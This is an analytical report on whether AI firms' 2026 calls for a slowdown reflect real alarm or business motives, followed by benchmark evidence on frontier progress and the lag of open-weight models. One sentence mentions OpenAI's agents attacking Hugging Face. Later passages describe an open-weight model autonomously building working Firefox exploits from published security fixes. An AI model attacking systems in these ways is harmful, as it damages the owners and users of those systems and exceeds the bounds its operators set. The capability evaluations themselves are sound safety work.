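In Thompson's account, rapid progress creates the danger and the business problems at the same time. Companies would therefore have the most to gain from a slowdown when they also had the most reason to be afraid, which would make the dispute hard to settle by looking at dates.

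## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

Within two weeks around the start of June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) discusses these events together, but their timing fits almost any explanation. The companies may have used the warnings to promote their products before selling shares, or the new models may have alarmed the people who built them. The timing may also be a coincidence, since AI companies release models and raise money so often that a warning issued at a random time would probably fall close to one or the other.

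An observation helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. If a patient has either flu or hay fever, sneezing barely helps a doctor decide which, because both cause it and the ratio is close to 1. A high temperature helps much more, because it is far more probable with flu. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives guidelines for using this kind of reasoning in process tracing, which means explaining a single event from evidence about the steps that led to it.

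Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that somebody leaks a year of a chief executive's private messages, and the executive sounds at least as frightened in them as in public. A reader might think this had an 80% chance of happening if the executive was sincere, and a 10% chance if the warnings were a sales pitch. The likelihood ratio is

0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

The reader should multiply the odds in favour of sincerity by 8. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now favour sincerity by 8 to 1, and someone who had thought a sales pitch four times as likely should now favour sincerity by 2 to 1.

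With four explanations the messages settle less. If they had a 20% chance of turning up under the stalled-frontier explanation, and the same under the relief version, a reader who began by giving all four explanations an equal chance should now put the chance of sincerity at

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 62%.

Amodei's September essay is much less informative than such messages would be. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that nobody can read the essay neutrally. People who already trust Amodei see responsible leadership in it, and people who think he is a huckster see more hucksterdom. Both groups may be right not to change their minds about his motives, since a sincere Amodei and a skilful insincere one would both have written something like it.

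Readers can also easily count the same evidence several times. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed Amodei on the day he published his essay, but their statements were not independent of his. All three had seen the essay, and each had reason to wonder how he would look if he alone stayed silent. If each of the four statements had a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of sincerity, treating them as independent would give a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, when the true figure might be barely above 2.

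### What each explanation predicts

The CIA veteran Richards Heuer advises intelligence analysts, in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, to list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then delete any evidence that doesn't help choose between them. Dhami et al. (2019) describe the method as a guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For the AI warnings, the table might look like this.

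| Evidence | Stalled frontier | Sales-pitch version | Relief version | Sincere alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Slow in an absolute stall; any pace in a relative one | Any pace, but the warnings exaggerate what models can do | Any pace, but new models cost more than they earn before they are replaced | Fast, or newly dangerous |
| Lag | Short or shrinking | No clear prediction | No clear prediction, though a shrinking lag would hurt income | No clear prediction |
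| Timing of warnings | After the lead shrinks | Before companies raise money | After commitments outgrow income, and before spending cuts | After alarming results or incidents, even when the timing is bad for business |
| Investors' reactions | They welcome limits on rivals | They pay more for the company | They have lost patience with spending and welcome a truce | No clear prediction, but warnings continue if investors object |
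| Policies requested | Rules that restrict followers more than leaders | Vague rules that don't limit sales | Joint limits on spending, or public support | Rules that reduce the danger, including some that hurt the company |
| Private statements | Worry about rivals | Less alarm than in public | Worry about cash | At least as much alarm as in public |
| People with no stake | Few share the alarm | Few share it, except by repeating the companies | Few share it | Many share it after examining the evidence themselves |

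The rows on progress and the lag can more easily refute a motive than prove one. If open-weight models have fallen further behind, the companies had no shrinking lead to protect, unless their leaders wrongly believed it was shrinking. If open-weight models have caught up, the companies had a possible motive, but many companies lose a lead without warning the public about human extinction.

The reactions that executives expected from investors matter more than the actual ones. Peck quotes Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence, who thinks a grave enough threat makes AI spending a necessity rather than a luxury, because companies and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves. The investor Paul Kedrosky told her that others fear warnings could backfire if the White House takes a stake in the company and dilutes everyone else's shares. An executive who agreed with Singh could therefore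 lose money on a warning issued for profit, and the share price could rise after a sincere warning from one who feared the White House.

If many people with no stake have examined the same evidence and become alarmed, it is easier to believe that an executive did too. Their alarm doesn't directly show the executive's motives, though, because a cynic can exploit a real danger.

The table leaves out calls for regulation as such because we would expect them under all four explanations. A company might want rules to hold back rivals, impress investors or spend less, and people who fear a technology also ask governments to control it. The details of a proposal are more useful, especially whether it would hurt the company making it.

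The warning of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, is no more useful. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) explains that securities law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, so careful lawyers would probably have included the warning whatever the executives believed.

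Heuer also cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possible explanations, and the table leaves some out, including Huang's charge that the companies simply want favourable rules and Thompson's view that they want time to build better businesses around their models. If the true explanation isn't in the table, someone using it can only find which of the wrong explanations best fits the evidence.

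### Costly signals

One way to learn about people's motives is to see what they will pay for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price, whether political, reputational or monetary, if they fail to follow through. It distinguishes four mechanisms and applies them to AI companies as well as to governments:

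- **Tying hands** means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs** are gone from the start, like the money spent on a test facility.
- **Installment costs** keep falling due, as when a company submits to continuing inspection.
- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the sender can recover them later, depending on what it does. CSET's examples include investment in models that are easier to interpret.

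A cost separates sincere companies from cynical ones only if the cynical ones would refuse to pay it. Suppose being believed is worth $10 billion to a company, in public goodwill and gentler regulation. A gesture that costs $2 billion is weak evidence of sincerity, because a cynical company would make it too and come out $8 billion ahead. If the gesture costs $12 billion, a cynical company would not make it. A sincere company still might, if it values the extra safety at more than the $2 billion difference.

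By this standard, the joint slowdown that Amodei proposed is weak evidence of sincerity. As Tursor noted, the companies would lose no ground to each other, so a cynic would have been just as willing to propose it. The lack of competitive loss may still be a merit of the plan, since companies will agree to it more readily.

Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, regardless of what its rivals did. This is an installment cost, but Karpf doubts it is a large one. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth of what the people around them earn to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The government requires banks to accept resident supervisors, but Anthropic can send its evaluators home, so it has given up less than it seems.

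Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic went public in November. This counts only slightly against Amodei, because someone who sincerely thought the most careful company had to stay ahead would also want the money.

Amodei's warnings may also have strained his relations with some investors. *Anthropic CEO整天神神叨叨，投资人受不了了*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported in August 2026 that some investors wanted him to talk less about AI destroying the world and more about how it would make money. It also said that he had responded coolly to their suggestions for maximising profit. He published his call for a slowdown the following month. If the warnings are a sales pitch, it would be odd to ignore investors shortly before asking them for tens of billions of dollars, although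 Singh's remarks suggest that other investors may have liked the warnings.

Even a large sacrifice can be weak evidence of how a company will behave later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and describes two problems that also apply to companies. In the power shift problem, a sacrifice that is large today becomes trivial compared with what the country or company making it could gain later. A cynical company might spend $12 billion on its reputation if it expected to control a technology worth trillions. In the type shift problem, intentions change, perhaps because different people take charge. A chief executive's promise, even one that requires a large sacrifice, is little evidence of what a successor would do, or what the same person would do under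 pressure from new shareholders.

### When several explanations are true

The calculation with four explanations assumed that exactly one was right, but they can all be partly true. Thompson thinks the concern about safety is real and that a slowdown would also solve business problems. Different people may also have different motives. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says but does not believe the same of Altman or Musk, so a verdict on "the AI companies" might be wrong about most of the people in them.

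It helps to ask whether Amodei would still have called for a slowdown in September 2026 if the best open-weight models had been two years behind, if Anthropic had had no debts and all the money it needed, or if OpenAI's agents had never attacked Hugging Face. If he would not have done so in one of these cases, the factor missing from that case mattered. Several factors may have been necessary. For example, a frightened executive might have kept quiet if speaking out had threatened to ruin the company. Fear and commercial convenience would then both have been necessary, and it would make no sense to ask what percentage of the warning each one caused.

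The stalled-frontier and financial explanations are hard to separate because a shrinking lead also hurts a company's finances. A warning that followed both problems would support both explanations about equally. To tell them apart, we would need evidence from companies that had only one of these problems.

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because its owner, Alphabet, can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits. DeepMind should warn less than its rivals if a shortage of money causes the warnings, but about as readily if a shrinking lead causes them. A company with growing debts and a growing lead would provide the opposite test. These comparisons are rough because the heads of the companies differ in many ways besides their companies' finances.

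### Convenient beliefs

A person can believe a warning completely and still believe it partly because it is convenient. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. After a series of American financial scandals, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

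Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people could set such a bias aside. They gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

In another of their experiments, volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. They gave the researchers a confidential estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by taking a side, favoured their clients. Loyalty seemed to matter more than pay, but with only 56 agents across three pay schemes, the experiment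 could easily have missed a modest effect of money.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) found a similar bias outside the laboratory, in a survey of 473 people at international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side, and more confident that it had the stronger case. The effect was about a fifth as large as in laboratory studies, but making the reward for accuracy ten times larger did not clearly reduce it. Debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side scored higher in the debates. AI executives have had years to absorb their own arguments, and they too are probably more persuasive if they believe them.

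It is less obvious which belief would be convenient for him. Someone who sells AI might like to think that it is safe, or that it is dangerous and his own company is the best one to build it. The second belief would fit Karpf's complaint that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. A person's inconvenient beliefs are therefore more informative. An executive who concluded that his own company should shut down would be hard to accuse of motivated reasoning. People also don't believe everything that would please them, as the title of *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) indicates, so showing that a belief is convenient doesn't show why anyone holds it.

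A company can also end up with many worried employees without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried about catastrophe. A company known for warning about the danger hires half of them and 5% of the other 900. It then has 95 researchers, and 50 of them (53%) are very worried, compared with 10% of the field. Their fear would be sincere, but it would mostly reflect who chose to join rather than what they learned there.

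The most worried people may also refuse to join an AI company, or may resign, as Coxon did. According to 华尔街见闻, Amodei feared that high pay was attracting recruits who cared more about money than about Anthropic's mission. If such recruits became alarmed after seeing the newest models, their alarm would be harder to attribute to selection, although their colleagues might have influenced them.

### What internal records could show

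Public statements show what a company wanted outsiders to hear, but board papers and e-mails disclosed under court order could show what its leaders expected to happen at the time. The board's forecasts of cash and of rivals' progress would show whether directors thought the company was in trouble, which matters because executives can only act on problems they know about. Dated drafts would show whether the safety argument came before the commercial one. Records of rejected plans might be the most useful, since a company that turned down a profitable product because it was dangerous, and never told anyone, was not seeking publicity.

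Vivid e-mails can mislead, though. After the financial crisis of 2008, lawsuits uncovered messages in which people who worked on mortgage securities called them garbage, which suggested that Wall Street had seen the crash coming. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by comparing the personal housing decisions of 400 mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities with those of 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers who had no special knowledge of housing. Managers who expected a crash should have sold houses during the boom, or at least avoided buying more. The managers in the study instead bought second homes and moved into more expensive houses, and their housing investments did worse than those of both other groups.

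The managers apparently believed in the housing market, even if some of their coworkers despised particular products. But Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, and their method could not show why the managers missed the danger. Bad incentives might have distorted the managers' beliefs.

It is hard to design a similar test for fear of extinction. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a general version of the problem. When people have a stake in what turns out to be true, the usual methods of measuring belief cannot distinguish people who hold self-serving beliefs from people who merely report them. Extinction is an extreme case, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen. An executive who fears extinction might therefore hold the same assets as one who does not.

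Private records have a similar limit. The agents in the experiment by Moore and colleagues were biased even when they wrote in confidence and earned money for accuracy. Board papers could expose an executive who was lying, but they would help much less in telling one who had weighed the evidence fairly from one who had talked himself into a useful belief. Some records may also be hard to find. 华尔街见闻 reports that Amodei writes his most important memos by hand and keeps them offline for fear of hackers.

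## Has progress at the frontier stalled, and have open-weight models caught up?

Researchers usually test a new model within days of its release. They have published enough dated scores to check, without access to companies' private documents, whether the best models have stopped improving and whether open-weight models have caught up.

### The case for an absolute stall

The summer of 2025 was the easiest time to argue that AI had stalled. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and many people had hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* describes GPT-5 as slightly better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others. Within days more than 4,000 ChatGPT users had signed a petition to get the older GPT-4o back.

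Newport attributed the slowdown to diminishing returns from pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Pretraining had produced the big improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4, but after GPT-4, making models larger and training them harder helped less and less. From about autumn 2024, the companies turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and he expected post-training to bring only small improvements. The models' test scores were rising, but the AI critic Gary Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than the 2024 ones.

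The title of *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) suggests a similar argument, but Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks the AI boom is a con, argues mostly from the industry's finances. He calculates that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to keep going. Even if he is right, that is weak evidence about whether the models are still improving, because a company's sales can disappoint while its models improve, or grow for years after the models stop improving.

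The quiet August of 2026 is the most recent evidence. Siegler suggested that, besides official vetting, the companies might have wanted to shut out rivals or limit spending before going public, or might have run out of computing power. They might also have been frightened by what they saw, and he noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back.

Whatever caused the pause in releases, it didn't last. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. People had also become used to more frequent releases. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the period that ended in 2024. At the earlier rate, a few weeks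 without a release would not have looked like a pause.

### What the scores show

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Models from 2023 and 2026 have few benchmarks in common, because the old ones became too easy. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they were evaluated on different benchmarks.

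On that scale, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129. So OpenAI's main model roughly plateaued, although Cloutier and colleagues think this was mostly because the company was trying to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. GPT-5 scored 150, less than three points above OpenAI's o3 from four months earlier, so disappointed users were right that it was a small step.

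On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. The frontier had risen 24 points in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and rose another 24 in the 15 months after that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that improvement sped up after companies taught their models to reason in late 2024, and that Fable 5.2 is above even the faster trend. Reasoning models came from the same shift to post-training that Newport expected to produce only small improvements.

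These scores are not exact. Lee gave Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by late October Epoch's score for it was 169. A point at the top of the scale also may not represent the same improvement as a point at the bottom. But a drift of a few points cannot account for a rise of 24.

The scores only partly support the claim in Amodei's September essay that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer. The best score rose by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in April 2026. It then rose at about the same rate until Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, or slightly faster if measured by Fable 5.1's later, higher score. The big jump came with Fable 5.2, two months after the essay. Amodei runs the company that makes Fable, so he may have seen the jump coming, but the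 public scores did not show one on the day he published.

METR measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on the tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, found that this length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 disappointed many people, but for that model the length was a little over two hours, which was roughly on trend and so no sign of a stall by this measure.

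Some of the tests have since become much longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. One, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the increases in hacking ability shown by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026, as among the largest since AISI began testing in 2023.

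Epoch also had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that requires many hundreds of connected decisions. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, while top human players win about 85%. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data probably included a great deal about it. Epoch therefore also tested models on the sequel, released in 2026, and Astra won 35% of runs at its hardest setting, which is somewhat easier than the original's.

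Solving open problems in mathematics is clearer evidence of progress than test scores, because models cannot have memorised the solutions. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In November, Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the same result without the outside force, with a great deal of help from AI. Another AI-assisted proof that month settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

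Computers can check proofs, which helps because an agent can try thousands of ideas and find out which ones work. OpenAI's agents also did about a century of work combined. The result therefore shows what the frontier can do with far more computing power than an ordinary customer gets.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests something closer to Amodei's worry about AI speeding up AI research. In each of eight open-ended research tasks, the model chooses the experiments and draws the conclusions. The same coding agent always runs the experiments, so differences in programming skill don't affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December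 2025. Eight tasks is a small sample, and choosing experiments is only part of a researcher's job.

Marcus's complaint about usefulness still has some merit, because a model can improve quickly for a long time without becoming good enough to replace any particular worker. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no help. Mantell and Stewart report that none could reliably meet Epoch's standards, and that they did worst on tasks that needed broad judgement.

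The frontier was not stalled in 2026. The heads of the leading companies were in the best position to know this, since they could see the autumn's models before anyone else, so it is very unlikely that they called for pacing to cover up an absolute stall.

### How researchers calculate the lag

A relative stall is harder to judge, because two people can look at the same models and calculate different lags. The simplest method has four steps:

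1. Score the open-weight and closed models on the same scale.
2. Take an open-weight model and the day its weights became public.
3. Find the first day on which the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high.
4. Count the days between the two.

Raschka (2026) does this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. His main example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), the model has about three trillion parameters and is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced in July.

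Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and its weights became public on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, on 1 September.

By 3 December the lag was 93 days, hence the estimate of about three months, though neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. If open-weight developers released a new leader every 100 days, each 60 days behind on release, the lag would repeatedly climb from 60 days at one release to 160 just before the next, and average 110. All three figures would be correct, but they measure slightly different things.

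The measured lag also depends on which date counts as the model's release. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights, so customers could use the model when it was 52 days behind.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was much further back. It scored 323 in December, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. If the leading companies mainly wanted to hold back American open-weight rivals, as Vaughan-Nichols's argument might suggest, they were worrying about the group that was further behind.

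Epoch uses a more elaborate version of the same method. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright.

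### Has the lag been shrinking?

Only estimates that use the same method can be fairly compared to find a trend, and several go back far enough. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb, uses a method close to Raschka's with a different index from the same company. Epoch AI made an earlier estimate of the average lag in October 2025. AISI tested hacking ability in both years. Cloutier and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide the history of language models into eras and ask how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each.

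| Estimate | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka: lag on release | 71 days (Llama 3.1, July 2024); 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3, July 2026); 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| yaroslavvb: lag on release | 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3, December 2024) | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| Epoch AI: average lag | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
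| AISI: lag in hacking ability | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |
| Cloutier and colleagues: time to match an era's first model | 8.5 months (reasoning models) | 4.8 or 6 months (agents, depending on which model came first) |

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier appears to fall sharply if measured from the end of 2024, but since Llama 3.1, a few months earlier, the lag on release has fallen only from 71 days to 64. Epoch's average lag has risen slightly.

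Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but they have only three eras and use different benchmarks for each. They also measure only how long an open-weight model takes to match the closed model that began the era, and by then the closed companies usually have better models. They describe the gap as moving in cycles, in which a closed company pulls ahead with a breakthrough and the others then work out how it was done. Tunguz, a venture investor, sees a similar pattern on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Open-weight models were far behind in 2023, kept pace with the closed ones for nearly a year after DeepSeek-R1, and then fell back when GPT-5.2 and Fable 5 arrived.

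The lag was therefore short in 2026, but it had been short before. Doctorow's figure of four months for Chinese models was about right in September 2026, and it agrees with a Mozilla estimate in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch's average suggests that a similar figure would also have been about right a year earlier. Kimi K3 may have changed people's impressions more than it changed the lag. 佘 credits it with cutting the lag from over a year to about four months, a bigger change than any estimate in the table shows for 2026. An executive could also have had the impression that the lag had fallen this sharply.

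### Three months or seven

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag about twice as long as the one Raschka found in December. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. That falls between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 and came out seven months earlier, in March, and GPT-5.5, which scored 162 and came out six months earlier, in April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

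Part of the difference is timing, since Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June and the Kimi weights from November, a lag of about five months. AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held" since its July estimate. But five months is more than twice the 64 days that Raschka found for the same model on release, so open-weight models seem to catch up more slowly at hacking.

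Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models reason about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA pieces. The top score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. A general index averages strong subjects with weak ones, so it can hide the fact that a company has a comfortable lead in one kind of work and almost none in another.

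How far open-weight models lag also seems to depend on the length of the task. In July AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a longer task that involves attacking a network, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill or failed to follow a long plan. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

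### What distorts the lag

Every estimate so far measures the lag from a closed model's public release, but the company has usually had the model for a while by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They guess that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. If it waited as long with Fable 5.1, Kimi K3.1 Pro's public lag of 64 days becomes 64 + 114 = 178 days, minus however long Moonshot kept its own model back. We don't know how long that was, but it would have to be nearly four months for the public lag to be accurate.

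Holding a model back shortens the measured lag of open-weight models. If a company delays a model for three months because it fears the model is dangerous, its public lead shrinks by up to three months, and a critic may then conclude that the company is warning about danger because it has lost its lead. Both Anthropic and OpenAI held models back in the summer of 2026, so their caution may have caused some of the apparent catching up.

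The lag can also be misleading, because it could lengthen if American companies stopped Chinese developers from copying their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation that autumn, and for two months after Kimi K3 no Chinese company released anything that attracted much attention. According to 佘, many people took this as proof that the Chinese developers had been copying all along. Moonshot said that Kimi K3's gains came from its own design, and then released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers the clearest counterexample to the copying theory.

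This evidence is suggestive, but K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of a model Moonshot built before the lull, and Anthropic's defences may not have fully worked. A completely new Chinese model that kept up with the frontier under the same restrictions would be much better evidence.

Tests can also make open-weight models look better than they are. When the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer measure their progress. If a closed model becomes able to answer questions twice as hard, but the benchmark has no such questions, an open-weight model that scores 97% will appear to have caught up.

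Developers can also train for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares nine benchmarks with public questions and eight with private ones. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch has noticed the same tendency, so it thinks its own estimate of the gap may be too short. When Epoch gave models some of its own office work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their own work, although Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests they chose.

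Most of these distortions make the lag look shorter, so the real lag is probably longer than three months. AISI notes that it didn't try very hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, which makes the lag look longer, but this effect is smaller.

A short lag on benchmarks may understate the advantage of developers with more computing power. A benchmark compares one copy of a model with one copy of another, so it doesn't show whether a developer can serve millions of customers or set 10,000 agents to work on a single problem. By Epoch's count, in the newsletter by Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. American companies may also learn more from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training directly on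 users' feedback.

### A short lag when everyone is moving fast

The same lag means a larger gap in scores when progress is faster. The best score on Epoch's cybersecurity index rose from 157 in March to 171 in October, or about two points a month, so a six-month lag meant a gap of about 12 points.

Rapid progress can widen the gap between open-weight and closed models again almost as soon as it narrows. Before Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the new model's score as 55, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap would fall to three points once Moonshot released the weights, which it did on 4 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days later. By early December, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot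 AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Someone looking at the index could have concluded in the last week of October that the frontier had lost its lead, and in December that nothing had changed since the summer. A critic who says that a shrinking lead caused a particular warning has to say how large the lead appeared when the warning was made.

A short lag can also be frightening for reasons unrelated to sales. GLM-5.3 was supposed to be six or seven months behind the frontier, but when Epoch gave it published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, it used the fixes to identify the flaws. It then built working attacks on six versions of the browser, without human help, for about $1,000 each. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards, so AISI regards the lag as the time defenders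 have to prepare. An executive who sincerely feared what the newest closed models could do would therefore also want to know how soon everyone would have something similar.

### Good enough

As Christensen's theory suggests, open-weight models can also take customers without catching up. Suppose there are ten kinds of office job, numbered by difficulty. The best closed model can do jobs 1 to 6, and the best open-weight model can do jobs 1 to 4. The closed model's maker can charge a high price for jobs 5 and 6, a third of what its model can do. A year later, the closed model can do all ten jobs and the open-weight model can do jobs 1 to 8. The closed model is still two jobs ahead, but customers now need it only for jobs 9 and 10, a fifth of what it can do.

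Whether this hurts the company depends on what jobs 9 and 10 are worth. If customers would pay ten times as much for them as for jobs 5 and 6, the company is doing very well. If they are about as valuable as the others, or only a few physicists need them, it has spent heavily on training and still has only two jobs to sell. Interconnects leans towards the optimistic view, since the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and leave open ones in "a state of perpetual catch-up". But it also says that a task becomes vastly cheaper once an open-weight model can do it, and expects such models to take over more of the repetitive work.

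AISI's tests suggest how large the saving can be. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. A customer who only had tasks like these would have little reason to care that a newer Claude was better at harder ones.

The saving is smaller at the top of the open-weight range, because a model with three trillion parameters needs a lot of expensive hardware even if the weights are free. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model. According to Willison, that is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same price OpenAI was already charging for GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model.

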